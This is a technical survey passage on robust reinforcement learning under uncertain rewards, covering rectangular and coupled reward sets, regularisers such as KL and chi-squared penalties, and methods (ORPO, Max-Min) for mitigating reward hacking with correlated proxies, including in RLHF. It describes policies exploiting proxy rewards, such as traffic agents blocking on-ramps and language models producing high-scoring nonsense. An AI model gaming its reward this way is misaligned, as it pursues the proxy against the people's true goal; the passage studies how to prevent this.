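Algorithms avoid the oscillation by taking small steps or by solving for the policy and the worst-case reward together. If $\mathcal R$ is a list of $K$ rewards, the joint problem is a linear program that chooses an achievable occupancy measure $\lambda$ and a number $t$ to maximize $t$, subject to $\langle R_k,\lambda\rangle\ge t$ for every reward $R_k$ on the list.

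Grand-Clément proves that if the reward set is compact (closed and bounded), some stationary policy is optimal. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, though it may need to randomize. Every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, so the two have the same return under each reward and therefore the same worst-case return.

This result assumes that the agent remembers states and actions but doesn't observe its rewards. In the two-reward example, an agent that does observe them knows after one step which rewards it faces. With $\gamma=0.9$, its guaranteed return rises from 0.5 to 0.95. This advantage disappears if the set also contains the average of the two rewards, (0.5, 0.5), because every policy earns 0.5 under that reward. Observing rewards also gives no advantage for any other compact convex reward set.

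### What rectangularity buys and costs

A reward set is rectangular if an adversary picking the worst-case rewards can choose them independently at each state or at each state-action pair. In a coupled set, the choice at one state or pair restricts the choices at others.

Rectangularity is useful mainly because it makes a robust version of Bellman's equation hold, so an algorithm can find the worst case one state at a time. It also guarantees a single policy that is optimal wherever the agent starts. If the rewards vary independently across state-action pairs as well as states, that policy can be deterministic.

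Coupled sets have no such guarantee, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. An agent acts once, in state X or state Y, and the rewards depend on an unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1. In X, action 1 gives a reward of $1-t$ and action 2 gives $-1$. In Y, action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives $2t-1$. An agent that always starts in Y should pick action 1, because action 2 could give $-1$. But if X and Y are equally likely starting states, the best policy picks action 1 in X and picks each action with probability 0.5 in Y. A higher $t$ then lowers the reward in X as much as it raises the expected reward in Y, so the average reward is 0.25 for every $t$, whereas always picking action 1 guarantees only 0.

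Rectangularity causes excess caution. In this example, a rectangular set would let the adversary combine $t=1$ in X with $t=0$ in Y, although the two can't both be true. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that applying the robust Bellman equation to a coupled set gives the answer for the smallest set that contains it and is rectangular across states. Designers who overlook this solve a more pessimistic problem than the one they posed.

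When the transitions are uncertain, rectangularity is often worth assuming despite this drawback, because without it even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The argument for rectangularity is much weaker when only the rewards are uncertain, because the problem is then convex in $\lambda$ even for a coupled set. Designers can therefore handle a coupled set directly if they can minimise a linear function over it.

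### A shared budget for reward errors

Gadot and colleagues study a coupled set with a single parameter. The true reward may differ from the nominal reward $R_0$ at every state-action pair, but the errors share a budget $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal R=\{R_0+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_2\le\alpha\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{s,a}\delta(s,a)^2}.$$

The worst return over this ball follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any permitted error,

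$$\langle R_0+\delta,\lambda\rangle=\langle R_0,\lambda\rangle+\langle\delta,\lambda\rangle\ \ge\ \langle R_0,\lambda\rangle-\|\delta\|_2\|\lambda\|_2\ \ge\ \langle R_0,\lambda\rangle-\alpha\|\lambda\|_2 .$$

Both inequalities become equalities at $\delta=-\alpha\lambda/\|\lambda\|_2$, so the worst return is exactly the nominal return minus $\alpha\|\lambda\|_2$. The adversary cuts each reward in proportion to the time the agent spends collecting it. The norm $\|\lambda\|_2$ is 1 if the agent spends all its time on one pair and $1/\sqrt n$ if it divides its time equally over $n$ pairs, so spreading its time out reduces how much return the adversary can remove.

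Other ways of measuring the total error give other penalties. If the absolute errors may sum to at most $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the largest entry of $\lambda$, because the adversary puts all the error on the pair the agent uses most. If each reward may be wrong by up to $\alpha$ independently, the uncertainty set is rectangular and the penalty is $\alpha$ for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

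A calculation with two actions shows the difference. Let the nominal rewards be 1.0 and 0.9, let $\alpha=0.2$, and let $p$ be the probability of action 1. With independent intervals, the rewards can fall to 0.8 and 0.7 at once, so the worst return is $0.7+0.1p$. It is highest at $p=1$, where it equals 0.80. With the ball, the worst return is

$$0.9+0.1p-0.2\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

Setting its slope to zero gives $2p-1=\tfrac12\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Squaring both sides and solving gives $(2p-1)^2=1/7$, so $p\approx0.689$ and the worst return is about 0.818.

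| Policy | Nominal return | Worst return, independent intervals | Worst return, ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| p ≈ 0.689 | 0.969 | 0.769 | 0.818 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.809 |

At the optimum, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.182 and the second by 0.082, which leaves both at 0.818. No policy can earn more than 0.818 against these rewards, so this is the best possible guarantee. The robust policy gives up 0.031 of nominal return to gain 0.018 of worst-case return, so designers who mostly trust their reward may reasonably decline it. The ball also leaves $p=1$ optimal if $\alpha$ is at most 0.1, the gap between the two nominal rewards.

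In larger problems, the two sets can give very different guarantees. A policy that divides its time equally over 100 state-action pairs loses $\alpha/10$ under the ball but $\alpha$ under independent intervals. But the ball excludes the case where every reward is too high by $\alpha$, which could easily happen if all the errors have the same cause. Which set is better depends on how the errors arise and on the radius.

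Gadot and colleagues follow the gradient of the worst return to find the best policy for the ball. At each step they compute $\lambda$, replace the reward with its worst case for the current policy, and take an ordinary policy-gradient step on that reward. Value iteration doesn't work here because changing the policy also changes the penalty. For tabular policies, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Ordinary policy gradient has the same rate in $\varepsilon$, but the robust bound grows much faster with the size of the problem. It scales with the number of state-action pairs to the power 2.5 instead of 1, and has an extra factor equal to the number of actions.

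The first experiment used small, randomly generated environments with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. The test rewards came from a normal distribution centred on $R_0$, with correlated errors unknown to the agent. Over 1,000 sampled rewards, the authors compared the average return in the worst 5% for the shared ball and for a rectangular set, which has a separate ball at each state. The shared ball did better and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. This is fairly good evidence against rectangular sets because neither method was trained on the test distribution.

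For larger problems, the paper adds a neural network that learns the visit frequencies, but the printed learning rule appears to be wrong. The flow equation computes the time spent in a state from the states the agent came from, while the rule uses the state the agent goes to next. Suppose an agent starts in one room, moves to a second and stays there. With $\gamma=0.9$, it spends 90% of its discounted time in the second room, but the rule converges to a frequency of zero there. The proof for the tabular case doesn't depend on this rule.

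The experiments with neural networks are therefore harder to interpret. They used a continuous version of MountainCar, with 200,000 training steps, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with one million. In each task, the agent received an extra penalty within a certain range of actions or positions. The range had a width of 1 in training. In testing, the width varied from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for the robot. Over ten random seeds, the robust method did better than PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, when the width was far from its training value. It also did better than domain randomisation, which trains on randomly varied rewards. But it beat PPO on the nominal reward too. A robust policy can't beat an optimal one on that reward, so PPO had evidently not found the optimum, and some of the gain may come from easier training rather than robustness.

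### Regularisers as reward sets

The term $\alpha\|\lambda\|_2$ is a regulariser, a penalty that steers training away from extreme policies. Many common algorithms already regularise by rewarding policies for acting more randomly in each state (the entropy bonus) or penalising them for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the KL penalty). Gadot and colleagues credit Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) and Eysenbach and Levine (2022) with connecting such regularisers to reward robustness, and Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) with extending the connection to uncertain transitions.

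A short derivation for the KL penalty shows why the connection holds. For any two distributions $\pi$ and $q$ over the actions in a state, $\sum_a\pi(a)\log q(a)$ is at most $\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, with equality when $q=\pi$. It follows that

$$\langle R_0,\lambda\rangle-\beta\sum_s\mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\min_q\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\Big[R_0(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

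The left side is the usual regularised objective, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. The right side is a worst-case return in which each $q$ defines one possible reward. To lower the reward of one action, the adversary must make $q$ larger than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that action. This makes $q$ smaller than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for some other action in the same state, which raises that other action's reward. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ picks all actions equally often, the KL penalty is the entropy bonus up to a constant.

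In the two-action example, an entropy bonus with $\beta=0.2$ gives $p=1/(1+e^{-0.5})\approx0.622$. This policy's worst return over the ball is 0.817, close to the best possible worst-case return of 0.818. Designers who use entropy for other reasons may therefore also get useful protection against uncertain rewards without changing their method.

However, users don't choose which rewards that protection covers, because the formula fixes the reward set once they have chosen $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The set can't reflect, for example, that they measured one reward carefully and guessed another. According to Gadot and colleagues, the earlier studies also all use rectangular sets. An entropy bonus of this kind encourages varied actions within each state but not varied states, so an agent can act at random in one corner of a building and never leave it.

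The opposite problem is that small changes in behaviour can lead to very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy that is slightly more likely than the reference policy to give less insulin has similar action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

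### Rewards that fail away from familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues also object to sets that limit the size of the reward error everywhere. They argue that in many realistic failures, the specified reward (the proxy) is reasonable in ordinary situations but wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in unusual ones. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator try to improve the flow among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Average speed and short commutes go together in normal driving, but a policy trained on speed alone blocks the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while other drivers wait indefinitely.

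Their definition compares the proxy reward with the true reward under a base policy, such as normal human driving. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The definition yields a guarantee. Let $\lambda_b$ be the base policy's occupancy measure, and let $c$ be the new policy's gain in proxy return, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The distance between the two policies is the chi-squared divergence,

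$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\lambda(s,a)^2}{\lambda_b(s,a)}-1 .$$

The gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

$$\frac1r\Big(c-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

provided that the new policy visits only pairs that the base policy also visits. This suggests maximising the proxy return minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which Laidlaw and colleagues call occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

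By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, ORPO is itself a reward-robust method. If the squared reward errors, weighted by $\lambda_b$, sum to at most $\alpha^2$ and the errors average zero under the base policy, then the worst return is the proxy return minus $\alpha\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The weights let the adversary choose larger errors where the base policy rarely goes.

The unweighted ball favours spreading time evenly over all state-action pairs, including ones that nobody has tried, while the weighted ball favours staying close to the base policy. Both policies are robust under expected return, and they differ only in where the designers think the reward is likely to be wrong. The weighted ball is much more convincing for a proxy that people designed with familiar behaviour in mind.

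Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a small tomato-watering gridworld and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's responses. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds; higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
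|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every task. Training with the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and a penalty that keeps the policy from behaving badly can't supply that missing goal.

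Most of the benefit seems to come from penalising occupancy rather than from using $\chi^2$ instead of KL. In the insulin task, moving the KL penalty from actions to occupancy improved the score from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to $\chi^2$ added only another 1.3. These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which was chosen using the true reward. Designers who don't know the true reward can't do this, so they would probably get somewhat worse results.

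### Training against every correlated reward

ORPO's guarantee is a lower bound, not the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact value. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy $\tilde R$ then has the form

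$$R=r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with $\tilde R$. The adversary can choose only $Z$, and the worst choice gives a return of

$$r\,c-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-c^2}.$$

The term $c^2$ appears because the policy departs from the base policy partly by doing more of what the proxy rewards. The adversary can't exploit that part of the departure, since $Z$ is uncorrelated with the proxy. The resulting method, Max-Min, maximises this expression.

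The exact formula gives a better estimate of the worst case, but it doesn't certify any more policies as safe, meaning guaranteed to improve on the base policy. ORPO's bound is positive when $c>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Max-Min's worst return is positive when $r\,c>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-c^2}$, and squaring and rearranging this gives the same condition. The two methods may still rank policies differently.

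The condition is also hard to meet. The ratio $c/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the correlation, under the base policy, between the proxy and the factor $\lambda/\lambda_b$ by which the new policy changes the time spent on each pair. It must exceed $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $r=0.9$, the value that Liu, Sun and Zheng used for insulin, the threshold is 0.44. With $r=0.3$, which they used for traffic, it is 0.95, so the factor must be close to an increasing linear function of the proxy. If no achievable policy passes the threshold, keeping the base policy is best under either objective.

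Both methods estimate $\lambda/\lambda_b$ with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The proven error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about 16 times as much data. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO trained its discriminator too little and still visited pairs that the base policy never visited. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return.

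They compared the methods on the same five tasks, with five seeds each. Max-Min had the highest worst-case return and was competitive on the true reward. Its worst-case result is partly to be expected, because Max-Min trains on the quantity that this test measures. The scores also leave out any run in which the agent visited a pair unknown to the base policy, and the authors report the time spent on such pairs separately. The reward could be arbitrarily bad on these pairs, so the worst-case scores are too favourable to policies that visit them.

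A second, more informative test in the traffic and pandemic tasks used 1,000 rewards sampled at each of several correlation levels, including levels that the policies had not been trained for. Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried to make the set less pessimistic by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The adversary can then change only the weights, and designers can see from the worst weights which feature the policy is most likely to exploit. This version performed best when the assumption was correct, but it did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from training, while the general version's performance hardly changed. Restricting the set therefore helps only if the designers have thought of every feature that matters, and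 rewards are often misspecified because they haven't.

Their convergence proof treats the Max-Min objective as a general utility, because its penalty is a nonlinear function of $\lambda$. Their exact method for uncertain rewards therefore optimizes a nonlinear objective, even though it starts from expected return. Gadot and colleagues' ball-shaped uncertainty set also leads to a nonlinear objective.

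### Language models

Fine-tuning with human feedback is the most widely used application of these ideas. The standard method adds a KL penalty for departing from the original language model. By the earlier derivation, this amounts to training against a set of rewards. If the model gives a single response to each prompt, that response is the only action and no states follow it, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. The main choice is then between KL and $\chi^2$.

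The difference is largest for responses the original model would almost never give. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the KL set allows the reward to be too high by at most $\beta\log(10^6)\approx13.8\beta$. The correlated set with $r=0.4$, the value Liu, Sun and Zheng used for RLHF, allows an error of about 900 standard deviations. Reward models are often least reliable on text unlike their training data, though an error that large is hardly plausible. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the KL penalty could still let a model produce nonsense that scored well, while a $\chi^2$ penalty kept it closer to normal text.

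The measured benefit of $\chi^2$ over KL is small so far. In the table above, $\chi^2$ scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than KL's standard deviation across seeds (0.27). Either penalty is clearly better than none, but the case for $\chi^2$ over KL in language models is based more on theory than on these scores.

Another approach is to train several reward models and guard against the worst of them. The result depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over responses. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Taking the lower score for each response gives zero for both, so training has no reward to increase. Averaging each model's scores over the policy's responses and then taking the lower average gives 0.5 to a policy that uses both responses equally. The first rule is rectangular and the second is coupled, as in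 the example that opened this section. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's RLHF test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the original model's true reward and had a lower worst-case return than Max-Min.

Reward models stood in for human judgement in these tests. Liu, Sun and Zheng used a model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the "true" reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger reward model as the truth, and found that enough training could exploit that one too. The results show that a policy can resist the errors of a small reward model relative to a large one, but not that it can resist errors the two models share. The tests also did not cover language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where early responses affect later states and a penalty on actions is no longer equivalent to one on occupancy.

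## When a robust general-utility problem is a reward-robust problem in disguise

The ball-shaped reward set and the Max-Min method both turn uncertain rewards into a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure. Conversely, if the dynamics are fixed and every utility in the uncertainty set is convex in $\lambda$ with bounded slopes, a robust general-utility problem is a reward-robust problem with a particular set of rewards.

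This affects how much Liu and colleagues add to earlier work. They write that their framework strictly generalises reinforcement learning with a fixed general utility, the case where the uncertainty set has one member. They also call reward-robust learning a "linear special case", because $f_\xi(\lambda)=-\langle\xi,\lambda\rangle$ recovers it. They argue that reward-robust methods don't extend directly to general utilities. They are right about both special cases, but whether the framework can express anything new depends on whether the converse holds, which they don't discuss.

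In this section, $f$ is a cost again, so lower values are better.

### The worst case is a single utility

Let $F(\lambda)=\max_{\xi\in\Xi}f_\xi(\lambda)$. With fixed dynamics, a policy affects its worst-case cost only through its occupancy measure, so $\Gamma(\pi)=F(\lambda^\pi)$. Any function of $\lambda$ is a general utility, so the robust problem is an ordinary general-utility problem, whatever form the individual costs $f_\xi$ take.

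If every $f_\xi$ is convex in $\lambda$, so is $F$. Take two occupancy measures and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. For every $\xi$,

$$f_\xi\big(w\lambda_1+(1-w)\lambda_2\big)\le w f_\xi(\lambda_1)+(1-w)f_\xi(\lambda_2)\le wF(\lambda_1)+(1-w)F(\lambda_2).$$

The right side doesn't depend on $\xi$, so the bound also holds for the worst $\xi$, which turns the left side into $F$. The argument doesn't require the costs to be concave in $\xi$.

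However, the maximum of smooth functions can have corners. In the target-share example, each squared cost is smooth, but $F$ has a corner at $p=0.7$. Many convergence proofs for fixed utilities require the slope to change gradually, so they don't cover this $F$, and in that narrower sense the robust framework goes beyond them.

But the corner can't occur in the first of Liu and colleagues' two settings, where the cost is strongly concave in $\xi$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. The worst $\xi$ is then unique and moves gradually as $\lambda$ changes, so the slope of $F$ changes gradually too. $F$ then satisfies the conditions they place on a single fixed utility. The remaining difference is computational, because evaluating $F$ requires searching for the worst $\xi$.

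### From tangent planes to linear costs

A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes, and it meets each plane at the point of contact. At a corner, several planes touch the function, and any of them will do. The slope of such a plane is called a subgradient. If $g_\nu$ is a subgradient of $F$ at the occupancy measure $\nu$, then

$$F(\lambda)=\max_{\nu}\big\{F(\nu)+\langle g_\nu,\lambda-\nu\rangle\big\},$$

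with the maximum at $\nu=\lambda$.

Each plane consists of a linear part, $\langle g_\nu,\lambda\rangle$, and a constant, $b_\nu=F(\nu)-\langle g_\nu,\nu\rangle$. Expected return has no room for a constant, but the shares in $\lambda$ sum to one, so adding $b_\nu$ to the cost of every state-action pair adds exactly $b_\nu$ to the total. With $c_\nu(s,a)=g_\nu(s,a)+b_\nu$, and $C$ for the set of all these cost functions, the problem becomes

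$$\min_\pi F(\lambda^\pi)=\min_\pi\max_{c\in C}\ \langle c,\lambda^\pi\rangle .$$

This is a reward-robust problem with rewards $-c$. If the subgradients are bounded, so is $C$. Adding all averages and limits of its members makes $C$ convex and closed without changing the worst case. The results for coupled reward sets then apply, including the strong duality that Grand-Clément proves for convex compact sets. Strong duality means that the best guaranteed cost is the same whether the policy or the reward function is chosen first.

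Two tangent lines are enough to solve the target-share example. At $p=0.7$, the cost for a target of 0.5 has value 0.04 and slope 0.4, so its tangent is $0.04+0.4(p-0.7)=0.4p-0.24$. Setting $p=1$ gives the cost of action 1, which is 0.16, and setting $p=0$ gives the cost of action 2, which is $-0.24$. The cost for a target of 0.9 has the same value there and slope $-0.4$, so its tangent is $0.32-0.4p$, and the two actions cost $-0.08$ and 0.32. The reward-robust problem is

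$$\min_p\ \max\{0.16p-0.24(1-p),\ -0.08p+0.32(1-p)\}.$$

The first cost rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the best policy makes them equal. Solving $0.4p-0.24=0.32-0.4p$ gives $p=0.7$ and a value of 0.04, as before. The two lines don't match $F$ everywhere, since at $p=1$ they give 0.16, while the true worst-case cost is 0.25. Matching $F$ everywhere requires a tangent at each $p$.

The conversion also covers the example that Liu and colleagues use to motivate their second algorithm. It is the feature-coverage task, except that the features at deployment are $W\psi(s,a)$, where $\psi$ is a known base feature vector and $W$ is an uncertain matrix. Since the smallest eigenvalue is a minimum over directions $v$ of length one, the robust problem is

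$$\min_\pi\ \max_{W,\,v}\ \sum_{s,a}\lambda^\pi(s,a)\Big[-\big(v^\top W\psi(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

which is a reward-robust problem with the rewards $(v^\top W\psi)^2$. The cost is not concave in $W$, so the worst case may be hard to find, but the objective is still a worst-case expected return.

### Earlier versions of the equivalence

The equivalence is older than the robust general-utility framework. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved it for maximising any concave utility, subject to a mild continuity condition. In their proof, an adversary may choose any bounded reward function but incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. The penalty comes from the Fenchel conjugate of the cost, $f^*(y)=\max_\lambda\{\langle y,\lambda\rangle-f(\lambda)\}$, where $y$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. If $y$ is the slope of $f$ at $\nu$, then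 $f^*(y)=\langle y,\nu\rangle-f(\nu)=-b_\nu$. Moving the constant $b_\nu$ into the costs therefore turns the penalised adversary into one with a fixed set of choices.

Two related papers approach the result differently. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that reward-robust problems are regularised problems. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) identifies the adversary's costs with the gradients of the utility and relates them to mean-field games, in which an agent's reward depends on how a population behaves.

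Husain and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy for the utility is optimal for the worst-case reward, which they find striking because it brings general utilities back under ordinary reward maximisation. This result can be weak, however. In the target-share example, the adversary's best choice is the average of the two cost pairs, which assigns a cost of 0.04 to both actions, so every policy is optimal for it, including $p=0.7$. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, treat this kind of indifference as a condition for equilibrium between agent and adversary and use it to check that a regularised policy is optimal.

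### A game between a policy player and a cost player

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, turn the equivalence into an algorithm. They write the problem as

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{y}\ \big\{\langle y,\lambda\rangle-f^*(y)\big\},$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the achievable occupancy measures and $y$ over the slopes of $f$. In each of $K$ rounds, the cost player chooses $y$ on the basis of the occupancy measures so far. The policy player then applies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the reward $-y$. At the end, the algorithm returns the average of the $K$ occupancy measures, $\bar\lambda$.

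The guarantee depends on each player's average regret, the amount by which its average result falls short of the best single choice in hindsight. If the policy player's regret is at most $\epsilon_K$ and the cost player's is at most $\delta_K$, then

$$f(\bar\lambda)\le f_{\text{opt}}+\epsilon_K+\delta_K .$$

This follows from two bounds on the average cost over the rounds. The average is at least $f(\bar\lambda)-\delta_K$ because the cost player has little regret. It is also at most $f_{\text{opt}}+\epsilon_K$, since the policy player's low regret keeps it within $\epsilon_K$ of the optimal policy's average cost against the same sequence, which never exceeds $f_{\text{opt}}$. Standard online learning methods have average regret proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so the total error $\delta_K+\epsilon_K$ shrinks at that rate.

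The two cost pairs from the target-share example illustrate the algorithm. At each step, the cost player chooses the pair that is worse for the average policy so far, and the policy player responds with the lower-cost action. If the policy player starts with action 1, the average is $p=1$, the first pair is worse, and the response is action 2. The average is now 0.5, the second pair is worse, and the response is action 1. The first ten choices are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Seven of them are action 1, so the average is 0.7, and its worst-case cost is 0.04.

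No single round produces a good policy, because each round's policy repeats one action at every step. Designers must deploy the average, either by drawing one of the ten policies for each run or by converting $\bar\lambda$ into a policy that picks action 1 with probability 0.7 at every step. The first option brings back the single-run objection, since each run still contains only one action. The second is easy when $\bar\lambda$ is stored in a table but harder with neural networks, which don't store it explicitly.

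This cost player uses a rule called "follow the leader". For a smooth cost, the rule uses the gradient at the average occupancy, and with a policy player that solves each round fully, it gives the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for convex problems. A worst-case objective may have corners, where follow the leader can fail in higher dimensions, although it succeeds here. Mirror descent, another cost player that Zahavy and colleagues analyse, changes the costs in small steps and is safer for such objectives.

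Zahavy and colleagues also show that solving each round almost fully wastes samples. Ignoring logarithms, that approach needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$ to reach an error of $\epsilon$, whereas a policy player that makes one update per round needs about $1/\epsilon^2$. Both counts assume that the cost player is given the occupancy measure. If the algorithm must estimate it from fresh samples each round, the total returns to $1/\epsilon^3$. They conjecture that reusing old samples to learn the dynamics would restore the faster rate.

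The game weakens the argument that reward-robust methods don't extend to general utilities. Methods that assume a rectangular reward set don't extend, because $C$ is coupled. But an algorithm for expected return can solve the convex case if it is given the right sequence of rewards.

### The boundary problem for entropy

Negative entropy doesn't have bounded subgradients. Its slope with respect to the share of time in state $s$ is $\log\mu(s)+1$, which falls without limit as $\mu(s)$ approaches zero. After the constant moves into the costs, the tangent at a distribution $\nu$ charges $\log\nu(s)$ per visit, which gives

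$$\sum_s\mu(s)\log\mu(s)=\max_\nu\sum_s\mu(s)\log\nu(s).$$

The reward for visiting a state is $-\log\nu(s)$, so a state with $\nu(s)=0$ has an infinite reward. Husain and colleagues' theorem still covers entropy, because bounded rewards can get arbitrarily close to the worst case without reaching it. But the set $C$ is not compact, and regret bounds that rely on bounded costs no longer apply.

Slightly shrinking the adversary's set solves this. Suppose the set contains only distributions that give each of the $S$ states probability at least $\eta$. For any $\mu$, the adversary can still choose $\nu=(1-S\eta)\mu+\eta$. Since $\nu(s)\ge(1-S\eta)\mu(s)$ in every state, the objective changes by at most $-\log(1-S\eta)$. With 100 states and $\eta=10^{-5}$, the change is at most about 0.001, and no reward exceeds $\log(10^5)\approx11.5$.

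The boundary problem also affects the robust general-utility framework, so it is not a reason to prefer that framework to reward-robust learning. Liu and colleagues assume that the utility's gradient is bounded over all distributions, which also excludes unmodified entropy, although they give entropy as an example of a general utility. Zhang and colleagues assume a similar condition to prove the error bound for their gradient estimate.

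### What the extension still adds

The equivalence does not cover utilities that are not convex in $\lambda$. Suppose a robot should keep to one side of a corridor, no matter which, and $p$ is the share of time it spends on the left. The cost $p(1-p)$ is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and reaches 0.25 at $p=0.5$. No set of rewards can make both sides optimal and the middle worse, because a maximum of linear costs is convex, and a convex cost that is lowest at both ends is equally low at every point between them. A designer who needs only one good policy could reward the left side, but a robot that keeps right would then score lowest.

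A more practical case is learning a set of distinct skills, where the objective rewards policies for differing in the states they visit. Zahavy and colleagues show that this objective is not convex. Without convexity, their game still gives a lower bound on the best achievable cost, and the cost of the policy it returns is an upper bound, but the two can be far apart. In the corridor, the lower bound is 0, and if the returned average is $p=0.5$, the upper bound is 0.25.

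For these problems, "strictly generalises" is accurate, but both of Liu and colleagues' convergence theorems assume costs that are convex in $\lambda$ and have bounded gradients. "Nonconcave" in their second setting refers to $\xi$, not to $\lambda$. Every problem the theorems cover is therefore also a reward-robust problem, and the problems that are not reward-robust are formulated but have no convergence guarantee.

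The equivalence still holds when the dynamics are uncertain. For a fixed convex utility, the worst case over transition probabilities is also a worst case over transition probabilities and linear costs together. The robust problem that *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* attributes to Chen and colleagues is therefore an expected-return problem in which both rewards and dynamics are uncertain. However, the same policy now has a different occupancy measure in each environment, so this is no longer a convex problem over a single $\lambda$.

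Even where the two formulations are equivalent, the original parameters are often much easier to work with. A task with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 numbers in each cost function, and the set $C$ links them in ways that are hard to describe. The same uncertainty may come from a single target share, in which case an algorithm can find the worst cost function by searching over one number and taking the gradient of $f_\xi$ at the current occupancy measure. A reward-robust method that handled $C$ correctly would need to find the same worst-case cost, so searching over the original parameter takes less computation without changing the result.

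The original parameters also make it easier to choose the uncertainty set. A dispatcher can say that the right share of jobs is between 0.5 and 0.9, but is unlikely to think of the cost pairs $(0.16,-0.24)$ and $(-0.08,0.32)$. The usual reward sets don't lead to these pairs either. At the nominal target of 0.8, the tangent of the squared cost is flat and its value is zero, so the nominal cost of both actions is zero. A ball of any radius around that cost makes spreading time evenly look best. A set that contains the two correct pairs but is rectangular across state-action pairs has worst costs of 0.16 for action 1 and 0.32 for action 2, which makes always picking action 1 look best.

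| Set of costs | Policy it selects | Actual worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| The two tangent cost pairs | p = 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Ball around the nominal costs (0, 0) | p = 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Smallest rectangular set containing both pairs | p = 1 | 0.25 |

The nominal policy, $p=0.8$, has a worst-case cost of 0.09, so a designer who started from either of the last two reward sets would do worse than one who ignored the uncertainty.

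## Choosing what may vary and by how much

Robust training protects a policy only against the errors in its uncertainty set, so designers must decide which part of the problem may be wrong, and by how much, before they choose an algorithm.

### Finding the mismatch

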